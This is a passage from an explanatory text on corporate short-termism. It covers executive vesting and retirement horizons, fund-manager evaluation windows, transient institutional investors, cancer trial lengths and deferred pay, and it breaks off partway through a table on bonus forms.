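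These replies are weaker for planned programmes. A board that approves a three-year factory expansion knows roughly when the spending will end and can set shares to vest then. It can do this just as easily when it grants the shares more than two years in advance. The rebound in investment over the following quarters counts against this explanation, since spending on a finished factory should not come back. The FAS 123-R study largely avoids the problem, because the companies abandoned the vesting dates their boards had originally chosen.

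Boards that time vesting in this way may themselves be worried about short-termism. They may avoid having shares vest in the middle of an important investment programme because they fear the chief executive would cut it.

### Executives close to retirement

Even an executive with no shares to sell has a horizon, because she will eventually leave the company. If her bonus depends on annual profit and she retires in two years, spending on research that pays off in year five lowers her bonus and benefits her successor.

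In *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem* (1991), Dechow and Sloan found that chief executives in research-intensive industries spent less on research in their final years in office. The cuts were smaller when the executive owned more stock, perhaps because she could keep it after leaving. Dechow and Sloan found no sign that the cuts were linked to poor performance, so a struggling business is an unlikely explanation.

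Retirement dates are not random, however. A board may replace its chief executive when an old line of research is no longer productive, or a departing executive may leave big decisions to her successor. *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies* (Aktas, Boone and colleagues, 2019) instead studied unplanned events, namely a chief executive's diagnosis with a serious illness, or the illness or death of a close relative. These executives tended to leave sooner. While they were still in office, their companies spent less on research and capital investment and paid out more cash. A shorter horizon would explain this, but so would distraction or a new dislike of risk after a family crisis.

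In the vesting study, the link between vesting and investment cuts was also stronger for older chief executives, though only on one of two broad measures of investment. This seems to contradict Narayanan's prediction that experienced managers are less tempted by quick results. Both can be true, because a veteran has less to gain from impressing employers but also less to lose if a cut looks foolish five years later. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much of her pay is about to vest.

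### What companies disclose

Researchers can study vesting dates because in 2006 the SEC began requiring American companies to list each grant of shares and options held by their top executives and to say whether it had vested. Even so, Edmans and colleagues had to estimate the quarter in which some shares vested, and they inferred the vesting dates of options from their expiration dates.

On 13 November 2026, the SEC proposed restructuring these disclosures. Three new tables would replace the present four, and one would show the status of executives' equity awards (SEC, 2026). The SEC says the changes would make it easier to follow an award from grant onwards. This could help investors who now overlook vesting dates, but if Stein is right, it would not remove executives' temptation to favour the short term.

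The proposal would also require companies to report pay for only two executives, the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of the five or more typically reported now. Researchers could still study the pay of the people who set profit targets, but they would lose data on other senior executives, some of whom run the divisions responsible for research and capital spending. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

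## Evaluation windows for fund managers

Most investors who react to a company's profit are professionals, and their own clients also judge them by early results. A saver can't tell whether a fund manager is good by watching her work, so he looks at the fund's returns. The *evaluation window* is the past period over which someone measures those returns to set the manager's pay or decide whether to hire or dismiss her.

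### Who judges the manager, and over how long

Savers judge a manager by moving their money, and they tend to put new money into funds that have done well recently. The firm that runs a mutual fund usually charges a percentage of the assets. At a fee of 1%, a good year that attracts $200 million earns the firm an extra $2 million a year for as long as the money stays.

Fund firms decide what their managers earn. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2018), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, collected the pay disclosures of more than 4,500 American funds from 2006 to 2011. About 79% of the funds explicitly tied the manager's bonus to investment performance, measured over windows that ranged from one quarter to ten years and averaged three years. Among the funds that gave figures, about 70% offered a maximum bonus at least as big as the salary.

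Pension plans usually hire outside firms and can dismiss them. According to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Performance Perception and Manager Selection*, staff review results every quarter, board members study records over one, three and five years and longer, and pension plans replace about 10% of their managers each year.

### What a three-year record can show

Suppose a manager beats her benchmark, such as an index of large companies, by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and luck makes the yearly gap vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Her *information ratio* (IR) is the first figure divided by the second, or 0.5. Most investors would be glad to find a manager with a ratio that high.

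Over T years her total lead grows in proportion to T, but the luck in it grows only with the square root of T, because good and bad years partly cancel out. The usual test of whether a record is more than luck is therefore

t = IR × √T.

The conventional threshold for statistical significance is a t-statistic of about 2, which takes 16 years to reach with an information ratio (IR) of 0.5. The table assumes that the manager's skill never changes and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next year's.

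| Evaluation window | t | Chance that she trails the benchmark | Chance that a manager with no skill beats her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 | 31% | 36% |
| 3 years | 0.87 | 19% | 27% |
| 5 years | 1.12 | 13% | 21% |
| 10 years | 1.58 | 6% | 13% |
| 16 years | 2.00 | 2% | 8% |

If trustees review a fund manager every three years and dismiss her whenever she is behind her benchmark, a skilled manager with an 80% chance of being ahead at each review has about a two in three chance of losing her job within 15 years. The same rule would remove 97% of managers with no skill over that time, so it has some value. But skilled managers are probably rare. If 10 managers in 100 are this skilled and the other 90 have no skill, about 8 of the skilled managers and 45 of the others will be ahead of the benchmark after three years. A trustee who picks one of those 53 at random has an 85% chance of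 choosing an unskilled manager who was lucky.

Checking returns more often doesn't help, because 36 monthly returns cover the same three years and contain the same amount of luck. If trustees wait 16 years, the manager may have retired by then, and if she was bad, she will have cost her clients money throughout. To learn faster, trustees need evidence other than returns, such as whether the reasons she gave for her trades turned out to be right.

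In their published study, Ma and colleagues found little difference in later returns between funds with different pay arrangements, after controlling for the characteristics of the firm, the fund and the manager. An early draft (2014) had reported that funds with longer windows did better, as one might expect if short windows reward luck. Ma and colleagues suggest that each firm chooses the contract that suits it, and relies on bonuses where nothing else keeps managers in line. That would explain why comparing funds cannot show what would happen if one of them lengthened its window.

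### Gambling late in the year

Savers have tended to add more money to winning funds than they withdraw from losing ones, which gives a manager who is behind a reason to gamble. Suppose a fund with $1 billion is 5 points behind the market in September. If it copies the index until December, it finishes 5 points behind and savers withdraw $50 million. If it makes a bet with equal chances of gaining or losing 10 points, it finishes either 5 points ahead and attracts $200 million, or 15 points behind and loses $100 million. Savers bear the risk of this bet, which has no expected profit. The firm benefits because the bet turns an outflow of $50 million into an average inflow of $50 million, and it collects fees on the money it manages.

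Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how investors' money flowed in and out of American share funds in response to returns between 1982 and 1992. They used the shape of that response to work out which funds stood to attract more money by taking more risk and which by taking less, given their returns so far that year. They then compared each fund's September and December shareholdings and found that funds changed their risk in the direction that would bring in more money.

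Year-end gambling by fund managers seems to have faded. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that before 2000, poor performers took on more risk towards the end of the year, but that they did not do so afterwards. It also finds less gambling when savers respond more evenly to winners and losers. This supports the idea that uneven responses encourage gambling, even though the later evidence weakens the original result. Managers also have a reason to avoid gambling because they can lose their jobs after a very bad year, as career-concerns theory would predict.

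### Correct trades that take too long

A manager can also lose clients while she is right. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes specialists who use other people's money to buy an asset they know is underpriced. Their clients don't understand the trade and see only the returns.

In the article's numerical example, with its figures scaled up to dollars, a company has 1 million shares, each worth $100. Pessimistic traders will put only $70 million into them, and specialist funds add all of their $20 million, so the price is $90. Everyone will recognise the true value at the end of the second year, but before then the pessimists may become gloomier and put in only $60 million.

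If that happens, the funds lose money on their shares and clients respond by withdrawing some of what is left, so the money the funds manage falls by 1.2% for every 1% they lose. The share price drops to $76.36, and the funds' money shrinks from $20 million to $16.4 million, with about $3 million lost on the shares and $0.6 million withdrawn. The funds have to sell about 8,000 of their 222,000 shares just as the expected gain from holding them has risen from 11% to 31%.

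It is reasonable for clients to withdraw money after a loss, because they can't tell whether the mispricing has deepened, the manager was unlucky, or she is bad at her job. If they knew how able she was, a loss would be a reason to give her more money.

Fear of withdrawals can make a manager invest less from the start. In the example, if the chance of a further fall is above about 35%, the funds keep some cash in reserve. At 50%, they invest only $17.4 million at first, and the price starts at $87.43 instead of $90. This precaution is rational for the manager, but it leaves the price further from the asset's true value.

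The withdrawals cause only about a fifth of the price fall in this example. If clients had withdrawn nothing, the price would still have fallen to $77.14, 78 cents above the actual price. If they had topped the funds back up to $20 million, the price would have stayed at $80. Most of the fall therefore comes from the funds' inability to replace the money they lost.

Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge other limits to their argument. Clients often take time to leave, a manager with several trades is unlikely to lose on all of them at once, and some investors have money that doesn't depend on recent returns. They also could not show in general that clients who respond more strongly to returns make prices less accurate. If a price recovers gradually, early gains attract more money to the managers who are right, which speeds up the recovery. Their argument is strongest for extreme cases, when the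 specialists have already invested everything and the price keeps falling.

### Why funds let savers leave at any time

The obvious remedy is a *closed-end* fund, which savers can't withdraw money from. A saver who wants her money back has to sell her shares to somebody else. Most funds are *open-end*, meaning that the fund itself repays savers on demand. *Why Are Most Funds Open-End?* (Stein, 2005) reports that open-end funds held 96% of the assets in American share and bond funds at the end of 2002.

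One explanation for open-end funds is that savers are better off when they can leave a bad manager. Jeremy Stein, who also wrote the signal-jamming model, argues that competition could make funds open-end even if savers would be better off with closed ones. In an invented example, 40% of managers are skilled. They can earn 30% on a slow trade that may show a loss halfway, or 15% on a quick trade that won't. Unskilled managers lose 10% if savers stay to the end and 5% if savers leave halfway.

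If every fund is closed, skilled managers choose the slow trade and savers earn an average of 6%. But one skilled manager can offer savers the right to leave. A saver who takes this as a sign of skill expects 15%, so savers move their money to her fund. The other managers, including the unskilled ones, must make the same offer or lose their clients. Once they all have, savers can no longer use the offer to identify skilled managers. Skilled managers then stick to quick trades in case savers leave before a slow trade pays off, and savers earn an average of 3%.

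The result depends on how much harm bad managers can do. If they would lose 20% of savers' money in a closed fund, savers would earn nothing on average, and an open fund returning 3% would be better. Stein assumes that closed funds would be more efficient, without measuring whether they are, and shows that they might still not survive.

Some evidence suggests that locking up investors' money lengthens managers' horizons. Closed-end funds buy more underpriced shares than open-end funds do, especially when the bet is risky, and hedge funds with tighter limits on withdrawals trade more against long-term mispricing than other hedge funds do. A survey that Stein cites found that 58% of American hedge funds locked up new money for an initial period, usually a year. Lockups don't fully solve the problem, though. Using a model fitted to hedge fund data, *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup*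 estimates that the average new manager still gives up returns of 1.46% a year to build a reputation. For those who survive the first year, the estimate is 0.8%.

### Hiring last year's winners

Pension trustees, like ordinary savers, tend to choose managers with high recent returns, even though trustees have staff, consultants and formal procedures. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) covers 3,400 American pension schemes and similar organisations between 1994 and 2003. These investors hired firms that had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but the firms stopped beating them once hired. Firms that lost their contracts typically matched their benchmarks afterwards and sometimes beat them. The schemes would have done no worse if they had kept the managers they dismissed.

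According to Steve LeCompte's summary of the study's 2006 draft, newly hired managers of American shares had an excess return of 12.0% before they were hired and 0.7% afterwards. A drop like this is roughly what we should expect statistically. Suppose skill differs between managers with a standard deviation of 1 point a year, and luck moves each year's result by 4 points, as before. We should then expect a manager who has beaten the benchmark by 4 points a year for three years to beat it by only about 0.6 points a year in future.

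These results show that trustees gained little by switching, but not that they lost a lot. Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase* reports a much larger cost, about $20 billion a year, from a separate analysis in which star managers trailed former laggards by 3.2 points in the year after attracting new money. But that figure compares stars with laggards, and a trustee who dismisses a star would not necessarily pick a laggard instead.

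*Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2024) compares the firms chosen in 5,245 American hiring decisions between 2002 and 2017 with the other firms that offered the same kind of investment at the time. Over the next three years, the chosen firms trailed those passed over by an average of 0.93%. Public pension systems account for all of the gap, with a shortfall of 1.17%. For other investors, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

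Recent returns were also only part of the reason for a hire. A firm at the 75th percentile of performance was about 29% more likely to win a contract than one at the 25th. A firm whose staff had connections with the scheme was 18% more likely to win than one without, and strong connections mattered more. A longer evaluation window would not reduce the effect of these connections.

Trustees and their staff are agents too, which may explain why they keep replacing underperforming managers with recent top performers. Knittel, Heisler and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Institutional Plan Sponsors Hire and Fire their Investment Managers?*, suggest that trustees and staff may be protecting their own jobs. It is easier to justify to a board hiring last year's best performer than keeping a manager who has trailed for three years, even if keeping her was the better choice.

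### From fund managers to companies

A fund manager who has to show results within a year or two has little reason to wait for a research project that pays off in year five. Whether her impatience influences the executives of the companies she invests in depends on how many other shareholders are also impatient.

Brian Bushee, an accounting professor at Wharton, sorted American institutional investors into three groups by how long they held shares and how large their stakes were. "Transient" institutions trade often and own small stakes, "dedicated" ones hold large stakes for years, and "quasi-indexers" hold small stakes in many companies for a long time (Bushee, 2004, *Identifying and Attracting the "Right" Investors*). Between 1983 and 2002, 31% of institutions were transient, 8% dedicated and 61% quasi-indexers.

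| | Numeric Investors (transient) | Berkshire Hathaway (dedicated) | CalPERS (quasi-indexer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio sold each quarter | 73.7% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Stocks held for at least two years | 25.1% | 75.0% | 98.1% |
| Average stake in each company | 0.4% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Number of stocks | 501 | 26 | 1,988 |

*The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (Bushee, 1998) examines companies whose profit was about to fall and whose managers could prevent the fall by cutting research. Managers were less likely to cut when institutions owned more of the company, which contradicts the usual complaint that professional investors encourage short-termism. They were more likely to cut when a very large share belonged to "transient" institutions, which trade heavily and follow recent price trends. Bushee argues that most institutions are sophisticated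 enough to see through a profit raised by cutting research, while transient ones may sell in large numbers when profit falls.

Other research supports the second half of that explanation. Bin Ke and Kathy Petroni found that transient institutions bought heavily while a company's earnings kept rising and often sold up to a quarter before the company announced the end of the run, while other types of institution mostly held on. Bushee (2001), in *Do Institutional Investors Prefer Near-Term Earnings Over Long-Run Value?*, found that transient investors invested more in companies whose value lay mainly in near-term profit.

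That finding is open to doubt because investors choose which companies to own. Transient investors might be drawn to companies whose managers already chase quarterly profit, or to mature ones with fewer research projects worth funding. *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value* reduces this problem by looking at companies that joined the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies. Compared with companies that gained few short-term investors on joining, those that gained many cut long-term investment and reported higher profits. Their share prices rose and later fell back. Joining the index changes a company's shareholders for reasons largely outside its control, but how many short-term investors arrive may still depend on the company.

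Whether transient investors reduce innovation remains an open question. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Transient Institutional Investors Really Impede Innovation?* (2023) cites research finding that companies innovated less after their shares became easier to trade and attracted transient investors. It also cites an opposing theory by Alex Edmans, in which investors who can sell easily have more reason to find out what a company is worth. If they trade on what they learn, the share price reflects long-term prospects sooner, and executives have less to fear from a weak quarter. The theory fits an investor who studies the company's research better than one who sells whenever earnings dip.

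### The Kay Review

In June 2011, the government asked the economist John Kay to examine whether the UK stock market served companies and savers well. Kay (2012) concluded in *UK Equity Markets and Long-term Decision Making* that short-termism was a problem, and blamed a loss of trust and misaligned incentives all along the chain from saver to company. He found that clients too often chose and monitored fund managers based on short-term performance relative to other managers. He argued that the shorter the evaluation window, the more a manager gains by guessing what other investors will do next rather than working out what a company is worth.

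He also pointed out that savers as a group gain nothing from this contest. If one manager with £1 billion beats the market by 2 percentage points, other investors must together trail the market by £20 million. Fund managers can make savers as a whole richer only by improving the companies they own.

Kay recommended that firms stop linking managers' pay to short-term performance and instead give each manager a stake in the fund, which she would keep at least until she stopped running it. He also wanted investment performance and company profits reported less often, and a forum where big investors could act together. Only the end of compulsory quarterly reporting was simple for a government to deliver, and few companies changed their habits when it came. CFA Institute (2012) noted that some of the other recommendations were for further reviews or steps before anything could change, such as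 an independent study of the measures and models that investors use. Kay's report is better as a diagnosis than as proof, because he drew on examples of bad corporate decisions and did not compare companies whose owners had different horizons.

### Choosing or rewarding patient owners

Companies can try to choose their shareholders. Bushee found that transient investors favour companies that publish forecasts and other news to trade on, while quasi-indexers favour those with good annual and quarterly reports. He advises executives who want patient owners to focus on the reports. The advice is plausible, but companies that stopped giving guidance did not then invest more, so changing disclosure may affect who owns the shares without changing what the company does.

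Some countries instead reward shareholders for keeping their shares. Under France's 2014 Florange law, a share carries two votes once its owner has held it in registered form for two years, unless two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting reject the rule. Supporters of such *loyalty shares* hope they will encourage owners to hold for longer and give those who do more say.

The extra votes go largely to owners who would have stayed anyway. CalPERS had held 98% of its stocks for two years without that reward, and a fund that sells three-quarters of its portfolio every quarter seems unlikely to wait two years for a second vote. The clearest effect is on control. A family that owns 25% of a company has 40% of the votes if it is the only shareholder with double votes. In 2015 the carmaker Renault asked its shareholders to keep one vote per share, and the French government temporarily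 raised its stake from 15% to almost 20% to block the proposal. The proposal failed, and the government gained more power over the company without committing more money for the long run.

Loyalty shares also do not remove the pressure Bushee describes, which comes from transient investors selling. If they sell after a weak quarter, the share price falls no matter how many votes the remaining shareholders have, and an executive whose shares are about to vest loses as much as before.

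## How much value is lost, and the case that short horizons help

An executive who gives in to pressure from impatient investors does some harm to her own company. Short-termism does large harm to a whole economy only if this happens often, the losses are large, other companies don't make up for them, and nobody with money at stake corrects the problem.

### Listed and private companies

Most American companies have no share price for an executive to protect, and the owner often runs the business. In a 2003 survey, 94% of the larger private companies had fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling shareholder managed 83% of them. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, used private companies as a guide to how listed ones would invest without short-term pressure. Accounting firms supplied the accounts of the private companies, with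 names removed. The study paired each listed company with the private company closest to it in size in the same industry, and compared the pairs from 2002 to 2011.

The private companies invested the equivalent of 6.8% of their total assets in fixed assets each year, compared with 3.7% for the listed ones. They also responded more to opportunities. When sales growth rose by 10 percentage points, they raised investment by about 1.2% of assets, while listed companies raised it by about 0.3%. Owners' liking for building factories could explain the higher investment, but not why it followed sales so closely.

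Listed companies might respond weakly because their managers want a quiet life. Asker and colleagues tested this by comparing industries in which share prices react more or less strongly to earnings news. Where prices barely react, listed and private companies were about equally responsive. Where prices react more strongly, the gap was wider because listed companies were less responsive. The quiet-life explanation does not predict this pattern, but Stein's model does, since managers gain more from boosting profit when investors read more into it.

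Asker and colleagues also followed 90 companies that went public only so that existing owners could sell shares, not to raise money for the business. These companies invested less after listing and responded less to opportunities. But owners choose when to sell, and a good time to sell is after the company's best opportunities have passed. The researchers do not claim that listing caused the change.

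The comparison provides little evidence about research spending, because the private companies' accounts don't list it separately. Its results also apply better to small listed companies than to large ones. About 71% of the matched listed companies came from the smallest tenth of the market, while the largest tenth responded to sales growth more strongly than the private companies did. The average listed company has seven times the assets of the median one, so a few very large companies hold most of the assets, and the loss to the economy could be much smaller than the average gap suggests.

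Asker and colleagues cite Shai Bernstein's finding that companies produce as many patents after going public as before, but less novel ones, judging by how often later patents cite them. This could happen because managers avoid risky research, or because inventors leave once they can sell their shares.

### Cancer trials

Researchers can rarely tell how long a cancelled project would have taken. Cancer drugs are an exception, because a company usually has to show that patients live longer, and this takes less time to show when patients have little time left. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company funded a 3-year trial for advanced disease, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for early disease.

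Budish and colleagues counted the cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread widely, about 10% of whom survive five years. Just over 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive five years. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Blood cancers help to test whether early cancers get fewer trials simply because they offer scientists fewer leads. Regulators accept blood-cell counts as an early stand-in for survival in these cancers, so a trial can be short even if the patients live for years. Among blood cancers, the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. Blood cancers don't seem to be just easier to study, because those with poor survival, where the stand-in saves little time, attracted only about as many trials as other cancers with poor survival.

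Even a perfectly patient investor would rather have a drug sooner, so some preference for short trials is reasonable. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private companies with public funders. There were 8.6% fewer public trials when five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher, and private trials fell by a further 4.4%.

That extra fall could come from impatience or from patents. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies nearly always file before trials begin. After an 18-year trial, a company has two years of protected sales left. The model in the study separates the two causes by comparing three quantities, each a discounted number of years:

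- M, the years of protected sales, discounted at the company's own rate;
- P, the same years, discounted at society's rate;
- L, all the years in which the drug is useful, discounted at society's rate.

The company's incentive, relative to the drug's useful life, is then

M/L = (M/P) × (P/L).

Impatience lowers M/P, and the patent clock lowers P/L. If society values each year at d times the year before, the company values it at only hd, and the trial takes T years (fewer than 20), the formula becomes

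M/L = (1 − d)/(1 − hd) × (h^T − h^20 × d^(20 − T)).

The table uses the lengths of the two prostate trials, with d at 0.9 and h at 0.95. Both values are invented.

| Ratio M/L | 3-year trial | 18-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patient company, endless patent | 100% | 100% |
| Patient company, 20-year patent | 83% | 19% |
| Impatient company, endless patent | 59% | 27% |
| Impatient company, 20-year patent | 55% | 7% |

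The second row matters most for the argument about short-termism. Even a company that served its shareholders perfectly would avoid most 18-year trials, because the patent leaves it too little to earn. This part of the missing research harms patients but not shareholders, so it is not short-termism in the strict sense.

Budish and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether patents or impatience does more to discourage long trials. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials longer than 20 years with a known sponsor. This hints that patents matter more, since impatience would make long trials gradually rarer, with no reason for a cutoff at 20 years, but the evidence is weak because so few trials last that long. Starting the patent clock when a drug reaches the market could settle the question, because it would remove the patent's effect without changing impatience.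 If private companies then took up long trials, that would show that patents had been the obstacle.

The study estimates that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits for results, a loss worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. This estimate covers the whole effect of waiting, which discourages public funders as well as private companies. Only part of the loss comes from companies being more reluctant than public funders, and only part of that from impatience.

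### Forty years of warnings

In 1980 two Harvard professors, Robert Hayes and William Abernathy, criticized American managers' "devotion to short-term returns and management by the numbers" (quoted in the Manhattan Institute's *Underinvestment Crisis Exaggerated*). Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, replies that if such warnings had been right, the damage would have shown up by now, and that it is hard to find. In an article for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, he argues that companies could hardly have increased their profits for 30 years while sacrificing their future. Both could have happened only if companies had become short-termist recently, but critics have made this complaint since at least 1980.

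Kaplan's argument counts strongly against the claim that short-termism is disastrous, because a company that skipped its best investments year after year would eventually earn less, whatever it did to inflate one year's profit. The argument is much weaker against the claim of a modest loss. In Terry's model, earnings targets slow growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which leaves the economy less than 2% smaller after 35 years. A loss that small would not be visible in a chart of corporate profits, which also rise when competition weakens or taxes fall.

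Share prices offer another test. Suppose one company earns $100 million a year from now on, and another earns nothing until year ten and $100 million a year from then on. At a discount rate of 8%, the first is worth $1,250 million and the second about $625 million. If impatient investors used 13%, the first would lose 38% of its value and the second 59%. The law professor Mark Roe is among the sceptics of short-termism who point to the high prices investors pay for companies whose profits are far off.

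Those prices are good evidence that investors can be patient about prospects they can see, but we can't infer much from them about managers. In Stein's model, investors value the company correctly, and the manager still cuts investment that investors can't observe.

Sampson and Shi used share prices to estimate how heavily investors discount each company's future dividends and value. They found that the discount rose between 1980 and 2013, both on average and within most companies. An earlier study that they cite found an excess discount of 5% to 10% a year. In its example, a project that costs $60 and earns $10 every year recovers its cost in year 9 at a normal discount rate, in year 15 with an excess discount of 5%, and never with one of 10%.

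Sampson and Shi acknowledge that prices have been at historic highs relative to profits, which seems to contradict their finding that shareholders' excess discount has risen. If a company's profit grows by 3% a year, shareholders who require an 8% return will pay 20 times this year's profit, while those who require 10% will pay only about 14 times. Prices and the excess discount could both have risen if interest rates fell by more than the excess discount rose. But the excess discount is whatever remains of the required return after subtracting the interest rate and an estimated reward for risk, so underestimating that reward would make shareholders look more impatient than they are.

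Research spending has also grown. Sampson and Shi report a tenfold rise since 1980, while the economy grew roughly sixfold; neither figure is adjusted for inflation. This rules out a general retreat from research, though if Bernstein is right, a company can keep its patent count steady while the quality of its work declines.

### The McKinsey index

Consultants have tried to measure the loss by comparing long-term companies with others. McKinsey Global Institute's *Measuring the Economic Impact of Short-Termism* (2017) reports that its long-term companies started with slightly lower research spending than the others but had spent almost 50% more in total by 2014. From 2007 to 2014, which includes the financial crisis, their research spending grew by 8.5% a year, compared with 3.7% at the others.

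The index behind these figures scores companies on five measures:

- capital spending compared with depreciation;
- accruals compared with revenue;
- whether profit grows faster than revenue;
- how often the company beats the earnings forecast by less than two cents a share, compared with how often it misses by less than two cents;
- whether earnings per share grow faster than total earnings, as they do after buybacks.

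Only the first measures investment, and it reflects growth as much as patience. Depreciation depends on what a company spent in the past. A company whose equipment lasts ten years spends about 1.6 times its depreciation if its spending rises by 10% a year, and about 1.1 times if its spending rises by 2%. A company in a booming market therefore looks long-term even if its chief executive thinks only about the next quarter, and it will probably do well for reasons unrelated to her horizon.

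The other measures have similar problems. Profit can outgrow revenue because a manager is squeezing customers, or because an investment from eight years ago has paid off. A mature company that buys back shares because it has run out of good projects counts as short-term, even though its owners should want the buyback.

Larry Summers, the economist and former Treasury secretary, argued that the McKinsey index largely picks out good companies with good prospects. On this view, companies can afford to invest for the long run because they are already successful. The McKinsey figures show that companies that invest more tend to do better, but not how much a weak company would gain by copying them.

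### Whether other companies fill the gap

If the chief executive in the opening example cancels her research project, a rival or a start-up might fund something similar. Jesse Fried and Charles Wang (2018) make this kind of argument about buybacks and dividends. Shareholders can put the cash that large companies pay out into other companies, including younger ones that need it more, so critics overstate the lost investment when they count the whole payout. If large companies pay out $100 million and investors spend $60 million of it on new shares elsewhere, companies as a group have given up only $40 million.

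There is plenty of room for money to move to private companies. Asker and colleagues estimate that they made 53% of American business investment in buildings and equipment in 2010. But projects are often harder to move than cash. A start-up can hire a company's scientists if they are willing to leave, but no outsider can restore a client-service team that the company ran down to meet a quarterly target. A rival's investment also doesn't make up for the loss if the rival would have invested anyway.

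Private money clearly did not fill the gap in cancer prevention. By 2015 regulators had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and Budish and colleagues found that every one had relied either on an early measure used in place of survival or on publicly funded trials. Patents explain this at least as well as impatience does, because they affect every private company equally. Other companies are most likely to make up for a distortion when it affects only some companies, as vesting dates do.

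### Who could correct it

A buyer who spots a company neglecting good projects could take it over, fund them and keep the gain. The threat of a takeover should limit the damage, but only large losses make a takeover worthwhile. If the $1 billion company in the opening example costs a buyer 20% more than its market price, correcting the neglect has to be worth more than $200 million. Reviving one cancelled project worth $5 million would not justify that premium. An activist investor with 5% of the shares would gain $250,000 from reviving it, which would barely cover the legal fees.

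Boards are better placed, since they pay no premium, but they know less than the managers they supervise. *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* examines returns on venture capital and on private equity, which buys whole companies, to see whether outsiders profit from neglect. It finds little long-term support for the critics. Asker and colleagues also cite a study that found no gain in productivity among American manufacturers after they left the stock market. This evidence counts against large, easily corrected losses, but small ones could persist for decades because nobody would earn enough by fixing them.

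### When short horizons help

Some theories go further than the sceptics and predict that a short horizon can serve shareholders. In Thakor's model, managers like long projects because they can extract more from the company while everyone waits for results. Suppose a long project is worth $5 million, of which the manager can take $2 million in pay and perks that nobody can yet challenge. A quick project is worth $4 million, of which she can take only $0.5 million. Shareholders would keep $3 million from the long project and $3.5 million from the quick one, so they should prefer the quick one even though it creates less value in total.

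Early results also help a board to stop a project that its manager can't bear to give up. Suppose a project costs $5 million now and $5 million next year, and has an even chance of returning $24 million or nothing (ignoring discounting). A board that commits the whole $10 million gains $2 million on average. If an early review catches every failure before the second payment, the average gain is $4.5 million. But some good projects start slowly, and the board may cancel them by mistake. Each such mistake costs it $19 million, so the board does better without the review if it would cancel more than about a quarter of the good projects.

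That calculation assumes that managers keep proposing the same projects. In the model of Gigler and colleagues, managers respond to early reports by choosing projects that look good early, and the damage comes from the slow projects they never propose to the board. Reviewing a project's own milestones, such as a laboratory result, should be safer than reviewing its profit.

Quick results can also reveal a manager's ability. A board that learns in year two that its chief executive is bad at the job can replace her three years sooner than one that waits until year five. Thakor argues that companies with short horizons can attract better managers when employers can't yet observe talent. In Narayanan's theory, by contrast, the wish to prove oneself early does harm. The two theories make different assumptions about long projects, which Narayanan assumes are simply worth more.

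A theory by Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong is sometimes grouped with these, but it differs on what serving shareholders means. As Asker and colleagues summarise it, some shareholders may encourage a manager to push up the share price at the expense of long-run value, because they hope to sell to overoptimistic buyers. Suppose a share is worth $50, and a fashionable acquisition would cut that to $47 but lead optimists to pay $58. Owners who sell gain $8, and buyers pay $11 too much. Shareholders as a whole, including the buyers, lose $3 a share, even though the board may have written exactly the contract its current owners wanted.

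### Telling useful pressure from harmful pressure

The best way to tell whether short horizons destroy value would be to measure the return on the projects they eliminate. The pressure destroys value if those projects would have earned more than shareholders require, and removes waste if they would have earned less. Average profits are not enough to tell which is happening, because they mix the eliminated projects with the ones that any manager would have funded.

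Research on blood cancers comes close to providing such an observation. Budish and colleagues found that the extra research there appears to have lengthened patients' lives, so the projects that long waits prevent elsewhere would probably have been worth doing for patients, though perhaps not always for the companies that would have paid for them. For ordinary companies, one could follow projects that are sold instead of closed, as when a drug company sells the rights to a compound it has dropped. If compounds sold shortly before an executive's shares vested went on to earn more, relative to their sale price, than compounds sold at other times, she was probably giving up good research. Lower earnings would suggest that she was clearing out weak projects.

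The order in which companies make cuts is easier to observe. Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues studied plant cuts that companies made regardless of productivity, and these did not look like the removal of waste.

A company's results after its horizon changes are also informative if the change came largely from outside the company. Kraft and colleagues studied such a change, in reporting frequency, and found that sales and profit per dollar of assets fell. At a drug company, such results may take more than ten years to appear, because a cut to early research can leave sales unharmed until the existing patents expire.

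## Deferred pay, holding periods and clawbacks

When a board would need ten years to judge a cut to research, it can defer part of the executive's pay instead. If that pay still depends on the company's performance in year five, cancelling a good project costs both her and the company money. Boards can defer pay in several ways, which differ in who owns the money during the wait and whether somebody has to decide to take it away.

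### The same bonus in six forms

Suppose a bank's head of lending earns a $100,000 bonus for an excellent year. The bank's share price stays level until year four, when a large part of its loans go bad and the price halves.

| Form of the bonus | What happens in year four | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, paid at once | Nothing | $100,000 |
| Shares that vest after three years | Nothing, because she has already sold them | $100,000 |
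| Shares that vest after five years | Her unvested shares halve in value | $50,000 |
| Shares that vest after three years, with a duty to hold them until year five | Her own shares halve in value before she can sell | $50,000 |
| Cash due in year five, which the board may reduce | The board decides how much to cancel | $0 to $100,000 |
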